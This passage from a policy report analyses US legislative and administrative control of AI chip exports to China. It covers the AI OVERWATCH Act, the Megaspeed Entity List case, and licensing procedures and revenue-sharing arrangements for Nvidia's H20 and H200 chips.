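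The June text also ends all existing licences for covered chips to countries of concern. Commerce would then have to refuse new applications until 14 days after it submits the strategy. The strategy has no deadline, so the administration would largely control how long the freeze lasts.

### Whether Congress could block a licence

During the notice period, Congress could stop a licence by enacting a joint resolution, which both chambers must pass and the President can veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

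The President would probably veto the resolution, since the Commerce Department proposed the licence. From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even united Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

The timetable makes this harder, because the Constitution gives the President ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, and he could use up more than a third of the 30 days by waiting. The June text also appears to contain a drafting error. For notices that arrive between 10 July and 7 September, Commerce must wait 60 days instead of 30, to allow for the summer recess, but a joint resolution still counts only if it is enacted within 30 days. Congress could pass an ordinary law later, but by then Commerce might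 have issued the licence.

Mast's original bill, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), gave resolutions a fast track in both chambers. In the Senate, it used the procedure for arms sales, which lets a simple majority bring a resolution to a vote even if the leadership objects. The June version omits the fast track, so a resolution would compete with other business for floor time and could need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate.

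The bill is modeled on Congress's review of major arms sales. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that Congress would be applying to chips the same oversight process it has used for weapons since 1976. Congress could originally block an arms sale without the President's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, and Congress switched to joint resolutions, which the President can veto.

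According to Khawam, members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales, and none has blocked a sale. The closest attempt came in 1986, when the Senate fell one vote short of overriding President Reagan's veto of a resolution against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. Reagan had removed the most contentious missile, the Stinger, from the package to win votes. In 2019 President Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override any of the vetoes.

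Khawam argues that Congress's real influence over arms sales comes before the formal notice. The State Department informally tells the committees about a planned sale, typically 20 to 40 days ahead of that notice. If a committee's chair or its senior minority member places a "hold", the department generally waits and negotiates. No law requires it to wait, but the custom survives because both sides usually gain from it. In February 2025, however, the administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel despite a hold.

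That is a bad sign for chips. David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, responded "Correct" to a post that called the bill an attack on presidential authority. An administration with that view has little reason to respect informal holds. The notice would still help by giving members time to question officials and publicise a bad sale. But it would not stop a determined President from getting his licences through, and only the outright ban on restricted chips would do that.

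### How lobbying removed the GAIN AI Act

A ban would also have to get through Congress. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act.

The House and Senate then had to reconcile their versions, and senior members do most of that work in private. Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support, and the negotiators dropped it. Weeks later the administration cleared H200 sales to China. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Huang said he didn't recall calling the bill "detrimental" to the United States, although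 he had said so to reporters.

Banks's office says the administration built the bill's core principles into its January 2026 rule on the H200, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The rule does limit each chip's shipments to China to half of its American sales. But the administration can change the rule as quickly as it made it, which Banks had wanted to avoid.

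### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The AI OVERWATCH Act had broad early support. Mast's committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, and a Senate version followed on 30 April with two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026). Its supporters then turned to the defence bill, as Banks had the year before.

In July Banks got his version into the Senate's package of agreed amendments, together with the Chip Security Act (on tracking exported chips) and the MATCH Act (on chipmaking equipment). A vote to begin debate then failed by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, as Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the size of the budget. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 to 206 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). That bill contained no comparable chip measures,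 according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

The Nvidia scandal changed the politics of chip restrictions. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it. Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both backed adding chip restrictions to the final bill. Republicans also had a reason to act quickly, because Democrats would write the next bill.

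On 4 December Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that all three bills had cleared the negotiations with minimal changes. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, shortly before Huang testified before the committee. The final text was not yet public, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

Published accounts differ on what the final AI OVERWATCH Act contains. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that the updated bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Three days later, Eastland wrote that the ban would last at least 18 months, which matches the summary Banks's office gave in July. A ban of exactly 18 months from December 2026 would end in June 2028, before the next President takes office. Eastland adds that the bill now includes language against remote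 access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, which the separate Remote Access Security Act also addresses.

It is also unclear whether Congress would keep its power to block individual licences. Banks's July summary mentions the certifications but no joint resolution to block a licence, while The Business Times still described a blocking power in December. Losing that power would matter less than losing the ban, given the record on arms sales.

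Trump could veto the defence bill, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants its military spending and will have to sign almost anything it contains. When Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, over unrelated provisions, Congress overrode him. A chip ban therefore has a much better chance of becoming law inside the defence bill than a resolution against a single licence would have on its own.

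Passing chip controls through the defence bill weakens the claim that statutes are more accountable than rules. In 2025 a few negotiators removed a measure the Senate had passed, and in 2026 a few added measures the House had left out of its bill. Members will vote on the package as a whole, so few of them will have to defend a position on chips alone.

### Commercial satellites

Congress has written an export control into law before, when it moved commercial satellites to the State Department's munitions list in the defence act for fiscal 1999. Two Chinese rockets carrying American satellites had failed in 1995 and 1996, and engineers from the satellites' makers, Hughes and Loral, had helped to investigate. A House committee later concluded that this help had made Chinese rockets more reliable.

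After the change, an American company needed State's permission to sell a communications satellite, or parts for one, to a customer in any country, France as well as China. State had no power to move satellites back if the controls proved too broad.

American manufacturers' share of the world satellite market fell afterwards. Industry estimates put it at around three-quarters or more in the 1990s and half or less in the 2000s, depending on what they count. The new controls probably explain only part of the decline, because demand for satellites collapsed after the telecoms bust of 2000 and European manufacturers were already improving. In a 2007 survey by the Air Force and the Commerce Department, companies attributed roughly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales to the arms rules. That was a small share of the industry's revenue, and the companies had a reason to report a high figure.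 The survey also found that compliance burdened small suppliers most.

There is little evidence that the transfer improved security. It did help to end launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets, and with them the contact between engineers that had alarmed Congress. But losing American customers didn't visibly hold back China's Long March programme, whose rockets had only one partial failure from late 1996 to August 2011. In 2012 the Defense and State Departments reported that most communications satellites could return to Commerce's list without harming national security. The defence act for fiscal 2013 gave the President the power to move them, and the new rules took effect in 2014, about 16 years after the original law.

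Critics of a chip ban can point to those 16 years. Khawam argues more generally that a statutory ban can persist through inertia after the reasons for it have gone, and he would prefer notice and review even for the most advanced chips. The risk is greater for chips than for satellites because chips improve faster. A threshold of 4,800 TPP already looks low beside the H200, and by 2030 it might cover ordinary data-centre products.

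The satellite case is weaker evidence against a ban specifically on sales to China. Congress repealed the worldwide restriction but kept the ban on satellite exports to China, which is still in force. The AI OVERWATCH Act resembles that remaining ban, since its own ban covers only countries of concern and it makes some exports to other countries easier.

Thales Alenia Space could design satellites without American parts, but a foreign chip designer would find it harder to escape American law because the foreign direct product rule can reach nearly every advanced chip.

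The most likely substitute for American chips is Chinese ones. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, a protected home market to grow in. Sacks has similarly argued that selling would make China's AI companies depend on American chips and bring revenue to American firms. But Chinese plants can't yet make enough advanced chips to meet demand, and the Chinese government has already discouraged purchases of the H20 to protect its own industry. Huawei may therefore get much of that protection whatever Congress does. The argument for selling would become stronger if Chinese output caught up, which is a good reason to review a ban regularly.

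### What belongs in the statute

Congress should set in law whether China can buy the most advanced chips, because that is the decision a President is most tempted to trade away. Requiring the President to notify Congress and let it review sales wouldn't protect that decision, because the President can veto any resolution. An expiry date would keep the law from staying in place through inertia. It would also give Nvidia a date to lobby towards, but that risk seems worth taking, given that satellites spent 16 years on the munitions list.

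The thresholds should stay with BIS. It should be free to tighten them at once, but should need the agreement of the other departments and 30 days' notice to Congress to loosen them. The June text comes close to this but makes BIS wait at least two years before it can correct a definition in the statute, even one that everyone agrees is wrong. Removing that delay would let BIS fix mistakes while keeping the protection against political reversals.

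The notice of each licence is also worth keeping, mainly because it would inform the committees. If Congress wants the joint resolution to be more than a formality, it should restore the fast track from Mast's original bill and correct the summer deadline. Even then, the resolution would probably work as it has for arms sales, by giving an administration a reason to change or withdraw a proposal before the vote.

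## Deciding which companies to blacklist

Thresholds determine which chips need a licence, but they don't help a seller judge whether a particular buyer in Singapore or Dubai will pass the chips on to China. The US government uses the Entity List for that, and BIS usually refuses licences for sales to the companies on it.

BIS added nobody to the list from October 2025 to November 2026, not even Megaspeed, which Commerce had been investigating since 2024. The delay led to a public quarrel between two Cabinet secretaries and several proposals for changing how the government decides whom to list.

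### The End-User Review Committee

The End-User Review Committee, an interdepartmental panel, decides which companies to blacklist. Commerce chairs it, and State, Defense and Energy are the other regular members. Treasury takes part "where appropriate", but BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the part of the EAR that sets out the committee's procedure, does not explain the phrase. The US Trade Representative, who negotiates trade agreements for the President, has no seat.

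A proposal to list a company goes through these steps:

1. A member department submits it to the chair.
2. The chair circulates it to all the members.
3. The committee votes within 30 days of the circulation, unless every member agrees to wait.
4. A department that dislikes the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Cabinet-level Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. A proposal that has no majority by the deadline also moves up a level.
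5. The chair sends the final decision to BIS, which drafts the amendment. The other departments don't review it again.

Adding a company takes a majority, which is three votes when all four regular members vote, whether or not Treasury joins them as a fifth. Removing a company or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote.

The committee can blacklist a company without proof of a violation if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so (BIS 2025).

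The chair's main chance to delay a proposal comes before the vote. The 30 days begin when the chair circulates the proposal, and the regulation sets no deadline for circulating it. Commerce, as chair, can therefore hold a proposal for months without missing a deadline. The department that submitted it can't formally appeal, because it can appeal only after a vote.

Once the proposal has gone out, the chair can't postpone the vote on their own. But Commerce can appeal if it loses, and its officials chair both higher committees, which also decide by majority. BIS has no deadline for publishing a decision, so it could delay again after the decision is made.

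### Thirteen months without an addition

BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) put 26 organisations and three addresses on the list from 8 October 2025, under China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The next additions came 411 days later.

Reuters reported in June 2026 that the US government was holding off on blacklisting the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, the Chinese memory chip maker CXMT, and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. The administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*.

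The committee could still act when its members agreed. Removing a company from the list normally requires a unanimous vote, and BIS removed one Chinese company effective 10 November 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *US Removes Chinese Firm from Export Blacklist for Smoother Trade*. On the same day, BIS suspended a rule that would have extended listings to subsidiaries.

Much of the gap therefore seems to result from a deliberate policy towards China, which a different committee procedure wouldn't have changed. That policy explains the Megaspeed delay less well, because several departments wanted the company listed.

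### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. The $4.6 billion figure comes from Bloomberg's review of trade records. BIS had no general rule against such rentals until November 2026. The suspicion that Megaspeed had sent chips to China was legally more serious.

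Commerce and the Justice Department published a joint statement on 16 November 2026. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) gives its chronology:

- In 2024 Commerce opened an inquiry after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
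- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges.

The two departments didn't mention the Entity List, although the missing listing was by then the main complaint against Commerce. Nvidia says stopping sales was its own choice.

Commerce was warned about Megaspeed well before the scandal. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate the company, which he called a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese state-owned cloud company, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). White House and intelligence officials began pressing Lutnick that autumn, according to Axios reporting relayed in Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed*. Axios's anonymous sources said he resisted because he feared a worse trade war with China, and one said he had personally received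 a memo on the company drafted by Marco Rubio, who is both Secretary of State and National Security Adviser. The sources also said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House, but Commerce says that conversation never happened.

The case became public in November 2026, when news organisations reported that US officials suspected Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, and that she had had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion about the spying claim. China's government calls the claim groundless, and Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025.

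The relationship matters to the listing only if it affected how Nvidia treated its customer Megaspeed or how Commerce treated Nvidia. Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence on the Commerce investigation. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing, so a listing would have threatened little of its revenue, though it would still have been embarrassing.

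### Who had the votes

On 13 November Bessent said that Treasury, Defense, State and the US Trade Representative had favoured a listing for months, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*. Of the four, only State and Defense were certain to have a vote, because the Trade Representative isn't on the committee and Treasury votes only "where appropriate". If Treasury had voted, the three departments could have carried the proposal by three votes out of five. Without Treasury, State and Defense would have needed Energy, which Bessent didn't mention.

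Even a tied vote would have sent the proposal up to the next committee, so a proposal in formal circulation couldn't have waited for months unless all the members had agreed to wait. More likely, the chair never circulated one or no department formally submitted one. HeadTopics' *Bessent Blames Lutnick Over Stalled Megaspeed Export Crackdown* reports that a draft order on Megaspeed was passed around inside Commerce and Lutnick never signed it, which suggests the matter had stalled before the 30 days could begin. But State could have submitted its own proposal, and if it only sent a memo, it is partly responsible for the delay.

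On 23 November, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of their involvement in diverting AI chips. The listing came ten days after Bessent's interview and on the day Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not claim the companies had diverted any chips.

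Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says inspections by BIS, Malaysian authorities and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal chip transfers, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. Alibaba called the listing of Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Bloomberg identified as its subsidiary, "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Bessent also blamed Nvidia, asking whether it had known its client and made a real effort to prevent leaks to China. Nvidia has since set up a board committee to oversee its export compliance.

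### Whether the listing stops AI chips

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the listing of Megaspeed had "ZERO effect". He argued from its wording, which requires a licence for all items "subject to the EAR". TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan, and those chips fall under the EAR only if a provision such as the foreign direct product rule covers them. BIS marks some companies' entries with Footnote 4, which applies a broad version of that rule to the foreign-made goods those companies buy. McGuire noted that Commerce had used Footnote 4 for Chinese companies it listed over AI chips but left it off all seven entries in November.

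He is right about the omission but seems to be wrong about its main consequence. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points to a separate foreign direct product rule for advanced AI chips, section 734.9(h) of the EAR, which applies to every destination.

Suppose a Taiwanese company assembles an H200 server for Megaspeed in Singapore. The chips exceed BIS's performance thresholds and are a product of American design technology, so section 734.9(h) puts them under the EAR without relying on Footnote 4. Because Megaspeed is listed, the export needs a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse. BIS spokesman Thomas Wackman likewise said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is unlawful wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

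McGuire's argument would have been stronger in 2024, when the AI-chip rule covered only certain destinations and customers. The rule might not have covered a Singapore company without a proven Chinese parent.

McGuire also observed that advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand had already needed a licence since 19 November. The listing goes further by making refusal the expected outcome and by applying the requirement to Megaspeed in countries that the November rule didn't single out. It also covers less advanced American goods, including spare parts and software updates for the servers Megaspeed already has. The listing changes less for Apex if it is Alibaba's subsidiary, because companies with a Chinese parent already needed a licence for advanced chips anywhere.

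The omission may let suppliers sell Megaspeed foreign-made goods below the AI-chip thresholds, such as weaker processors and networking chips, which could help it keep a data centre running or expand it. It's unclear whether BIS made the omission on purpose, and it could close the gap by adding the footnote to the seven entries.

Part of the listing's effect doesn't depend on American jurisdiction. Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise data-centre operators not to give any of the seven companies space or services. Losing either could hurt Megaspeed more than losing new chips, since Nvidia had already stopped supplying it.

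### A deadline for the vote

The *Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act* (S. 4840), which Senators Marsha Blackburn and Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026, would start the 30-day period when a department submits its proposal. Blackburn's office argues in *Blackburn Introduces Legislation to Limit Chinese Communist Party Influence on American Technology* (2026) that no statute now requires prompt action. The table compares the bill with the current regulation.

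| | EAR procedure | S. 4840 |
|---|---|---|
| When the 30 days start | Chair circulates the proposal | Department submits the proposal |
| Extra time | Only if all members agree | If all members agree, or 15 days if the chair and the proposer need more information |
| Votes to add a company | Majority | Majority, and the chair cannot override it |
| Grounds | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe the company is involved or poses a "significant risk" | Committee determines that the company is involved or "at risk" of it |
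| Licence policy | Committee can choose | Presumption of denial unless a majority decides otherwise |
| Deadline for publication | None | None |

If State had formally proposed blacklisting Megaspeed at the end of October 2025, the committee would have had to vote by mid-December. The bill would close the procedural gap that best explains the delay.

Commerce could still resist the committee's decisions. The chair would have to notify the Assistant Secretary of Commerce of a decision, but the Assistant Secretary would have no set date for publishing it. A missed deadline would also have no obvious consequence, because ECRA bars ordinary lawsuits against BIS. The bill preserves the appeal procedures "unrelated to" the committee, which leaves it unclear whether Commerce could still appeal a vote it had lost.

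The bigger limit on S. 4840 is that the President can tell his Cabinet how to vote. If he wanted DeepSeek kept off the list to protect a trade agreement, the bill would produce only a formal vote against listing it. That would still be better than no vote, because each department would have to take a position.

The bill's prospects this year are poor. The House passed an earlier version, the *Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act* (2024), in September 2024, but it did not get past the Senate Banking Committee. S. 4840 is in the same committee and isn't one of the three chip bills that negotiators cleared for the defence act. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

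### A vote for Treasury

S. 4840 uses the EAR's definition of the committee's membership, so it wouldn't settle when Treasury votes. Congress could fix this by giving Treasury a permanent seat. Treasury is good at tracing ownership, which would help because much of the Megaspeed question was about who was behind the buyer. A committee of five would also tie less often than a committee of four.

Designing the committee around the quarrel of November 2026 would be a mistake, though. Treasury favoured this listing, but a future Treasury Secretary who is leading trade talks with China, as Bessent did in 2025, might ask for delay. On a five-seat committee, Treasury could then block a listing with the support of two other departments. A Treasury vote seems worth having, but it would do little to speed up listings if the chair could still decide when to circulate a proposal.

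### Listing a company by statute

Senator Pete Ricketts proposed bypassing the committee for one company, Megaspeed. His MEGA Act would have immediately put it under a licence requirement, with a presumption of denial, and given Commerce 30 days to decide on a formal listing. He promoted the bill on 20 November, and BIS listed Megaspeed three days later. The scandal, the President's advisers and both parties in Congress were also adding to the pressure for a listing, so nobody can tell how much the bill contributed.

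Congress has legislated against named companies before. A 2018 law barred federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei, and Huawei sued, arguing that the Constitution forbids laws that punish a particular party without a trial. A federal judge in Texas rejected the argument in 2020. A ban on exports to a named company would probably survive a similar challenge, though a court might examine the law more closely if it resembled a penalty.

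The practical objections are stronger. Congress doesn't have BIS's shipping records and can't easily check a company's aliases and addresses. A company that Congress listed in error would need another act of Congress to get off the list. Megaspeed could also move its business to a new affiliate that the statute didn't name. BIS could add that affiliate in a day. Ricketts's plan avoids part of this problem by making the immediate restriction temporary and leaving the lasting decision to Commerce. It would be a reasonable last resort for a case that the committee refuses to consider, but Congress could not handle a hundred companies that way.

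### Reasons to go slowly

Faster listing would mean more mistakes, and mistakes are hard to correct. A majority of the committee can add a company on the basis of a risk, but a single department can block its removal. If the committee denies a removal request, the company can't appeal within BIS or get ordinary review in court.

If courts reviewed Entity List decisions, they might find weak evidence behind some of them, as a judge did in a case about another list. In January 2021 the Defense Department designated the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, partly because its founder had received a Chinese government award. Xiaomi sued, a federal judge blocked the designation that March because the evidence was thin, and the department dropped it. Had Xiaomi been on the Entity List, it would have had to appeal to the committee that listed it.

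S. 4840 would add to this risk by lowering the standard from a "significant risk" to "at risk" and leaving out any mention of specific facts. BIS might keep applying its current standard, but the bill wouldn't require it to. The bill's sponsors could fix that by copying the EAR's wording into the statute.

Small errors matter too, because exporters screen buyers by name and address. The November rule places three of the seven companies in Malaysia, while Malaysia's trade ministry counts only two as Malaysian. The third, PT Megaspeed International, has the "PT" prefix that Indonesian companies use. BIS may have found a Malaysian address for it or entered the wrong country. For a proposal that covers dozens of affiliates, 30 days, or 45 with the extension, may be too little time for the committee to check such details.

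A live criminal investigation can be a good reason to delay listing a company, because a published listing could prompt the suspect to move goods and destroy records. Investigators also sometimes prefer to watch the next shipment. In Megaspeed's case, this was a serious argument until June 2025, but little secrecy was left to protect after BIS agents had visited the site and questioned the chief executive.

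The committee can also decide to notify a company less publicly, with an "is informed" letter saying that particular exports now need a licence. Letters to the main server makers would have covered Megaspeed's other suppliers, which Nvidia's private "no sell" list didn't bind. But a supplier that gets no letter may not know to refuse the sale.

BIS can also legitimately weigh diplomacy when deciding whether to list a company, since ECRA covers foreign policy as well as security. After the joint statement on Megaspeed, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and promised "necessary measures", according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore cloud company Megaspeed*. BIS also depends on host governments to let its officers inspect data centres, and it could lose that help if it lists a company without warning the host government.

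But a decision to wait for diplomatic reasons belongs to the President, and someone should have to make it openly within the government. The Commerce Department can now make it by not acting on a proposal. Congress could require the listing committee to vote within 30 days of receiving a proposal and to publish any decision to list within, say, 14 days. Only the President or the National Security Adviser could defer either deadline, in writing and for a fixed period, with confidential notice to the two congressional committees. In return for faster listings, the listing committee should have to vote on each company again after a year, and the company should stay on the list only if a majority votes to keep it.

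## Deciding licence applications

Most Chinese companies that want American AI chips aren't on the Entity List, and since January 2026 BIS has reviewed applications to sell them H200s case by case. The review procedure dates from Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in December 1995. BIS has written the order's deadlines into the EAR.

### The 90-day clock

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has nine days after registering an application to check how the exporter classified the goods, ask for missing information, and either decide the case itself or refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Those departments may review any application, though each can tell BIS which types it doesn't need to see. They have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must give its reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them.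 Under BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, a department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.

If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee. The committee discusses it, but the chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, decides alone. A department that objects has five days to appeal. Appeals follow the same route as disputed Entity List proposals, through the Advisory Committee on Export Policy and the Export Administration Review Board to the President. Commerce, State, Defense and Energy each have one vote on both bodies.

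Only an official in a Senate-confirmed post can appeal a case to the Advisory Committee, and only the head of a department can appeal it further. A Pentagon engineer who thinks a sale is dangerous therefore has five days to convince an assistant secretary to challenge Commerce over it.

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 BIS registers an application to sell 5,000 H200s, or about 79 million TPP, to a Chinese internet company, and that everyone involved uses all the time available.

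| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | BIS registers the application |
| 9 | 10 March | BIS refers it to Defense, State and Energy |
| 19 | 20 March | Last day for the departments to ask for missing information |
| 39 | 9 April | Defense and State recommend refusal; Energy doesn't reply |
| 53 | 23 April | The Operating Committee's chair approves the sale |
| 58 | 28 April | Defense appeals |
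| 69 | 9 May | Energy votes with Defense and State in the Advisory Committee, and Commerce loses by three to one |
| 74 | 14 May | The Commerce Secretary calls a meeting of the Review Board |
| 85 | 25 May | The Board votes against the sale, again by three to one |
| 90 | 30 May | Last day for Commerce to appeal to the President |

The steps add up to exactly 90 days, the order's overall limit. The President has no deadline. If Energy had sided with Commerce, the vote would have been tied, and neither the order nor the regulation has a rule for ties.

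Time also doesn't count toward the limit while the applicant answers questions or negotiates conditions, while officials check the buyer abroad, or while the State Department seeks assurances from the buyer's government. The 30-day notice to Congress in the AI OVERWATCH Act would presumably add to the wait. Exporters can't enforce the limit, because the order creates no rights that anyone can claim in court.

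If BIS intends to refuse, it must tell the applicant within five days and explain what changes, if any, might allow it to approve the application. The applicant has 20 days to respond. The refusal becomes final 45 days after the notice unless BIS changes its mind, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

### Delays and approval rates

BIS took an average of 38 days to answer an application in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*. It handled about 38,000 applications that fiscal year and refused around 2%.

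Delays grew in 2025. In February the acting head of BIS, James Rockas, asked to review licences to make sure they matched the new administration's policy. The Semiconductor Industry Association, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions* (2025), said licensing officers had put some applications on "hold". BIS staff told companies and law firms that they didn't know when the pause would end. A policy review isn't among the events that suspend processing deadlines under the EAR, so the hold had no obvious basis in the regulation.

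By August, officials were calling the licensing backlog the worst in more than 30 years. It held up billions of dollars' worth of goods, including H20 chips. Tom's Hardware links the delays to unfilled posts, including some in the offices that handle China, and to the retirement of experienced officials under the administration's cost-cutting programme. The wider loss of skilled employees probably made the delays worse. Staff also complained that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had urged them to limit direct contact with companies, which makes it harder to sort out incomplete applications.

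Approval figures are hard to interpret. In the first three months of 2022, BIS processed 242 applications to supply Chinese companies on the Entity List. It approved 192 (79%), refused 19 and returned 31 without a decision, according to Al Arabiya's *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022* (2023). The approved licences were worth more than $23 billion, which Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called unacceptable. BIS replied that most of them covered low-technology goods, that companies tend to apply when they expect to succeed, and that exporters don't fully use many of the licences they get.

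BIS has a point, because a strict policy raises the approval rate by discouraging hopeless applications. It made a similar complaint in 2021, when McCaul released figures showing 301 licences, worth almost $103 billion, for suppliers of Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. BIS called the release "an arbitrary snapshot in time", according to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. But Congress relied on snapshots because BIS didn't regularly publish such figures.

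Commerce approved 879,000 AI chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, about 26% of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). BIS may have refused some of the rest and not yet decided on others. The low percentage doesn't show that BIS was strict, because buyers who expect it to approve only part of a request can ask for more than they need.

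### The H20 and the 15% payment

Nvidia's H20 shows how far the President can control licensing without using the formal procedure. In April 2025 the government banned the chip's export to China by requiring a licence. It told Nvidia that Chinese buyers might use the chip in a supercomputer and that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). AMD's MI308 came under the same restriction.

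When the administration reversed itself that July, Nvidia's applications joined the backlog. BIS began issuing the licences in early August, days after Jensen Huang met Trump at the White House, a meeting that other exporters in the queue did not have.

That month Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in a deal to secure the licences, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. Executive Order 12981 does not provide for the President and an applicant to agree on a price.

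The most direct legal objection is that ECRA forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application. The companies agreed to the payment in order to get licences, although the administration could call it a voluntary share of revenue.

The Constitution also bars taxes on "Articles exported from any State". In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exporters under that clause. The Court allows only charges that roughly match the service the government provides, and a percentage of sales doesn't match any service. But TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and those shipped straight from there to China are arguably not exported from any State.

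A court may never settle either question. The companies with the clearest grounds to sue had accepted the terms and could have lost their licences by suing. Little money turned out to be at stake, because Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

The payment is also hard to justify as policy. Taking 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China doesn't make them any safer, and if they aren't dangerous, there is little reason to require a licence. The best defence is that Trump had decided to allow the sales anyway, so the public might as well get a share. But the government then earns more when it approves more sales, and other companies learn that a refusal may be negotiable.

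### The H200 and presidential control

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and wrote that 25% would go to the United States (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chair of the House China committee, asked Commerce to brief him by 15 January on the evidence behind the decision. BIS published its final rule in the Federal Register that day.

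This time the government collects the money as an import duty. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains that each H200 travels from Taiwan to the United States for inspection, incurs a 25% tariff on arrival and then goes on to China. This is probably one reason BIS presumes it will refuse a licence if the chip is shipped to China from a warehouse in a third country.

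The tariff has a stronger legal basis than the 2025 payment, because Congress has let the President impose tariffs on imports that threaten national security. But it exempts chips for American data centres, so it falls mainly on chips about to be exported. A challenger could argue that it is really an export tax, and routing the chips through the United States makes that argument easier because they are now exported from a State.

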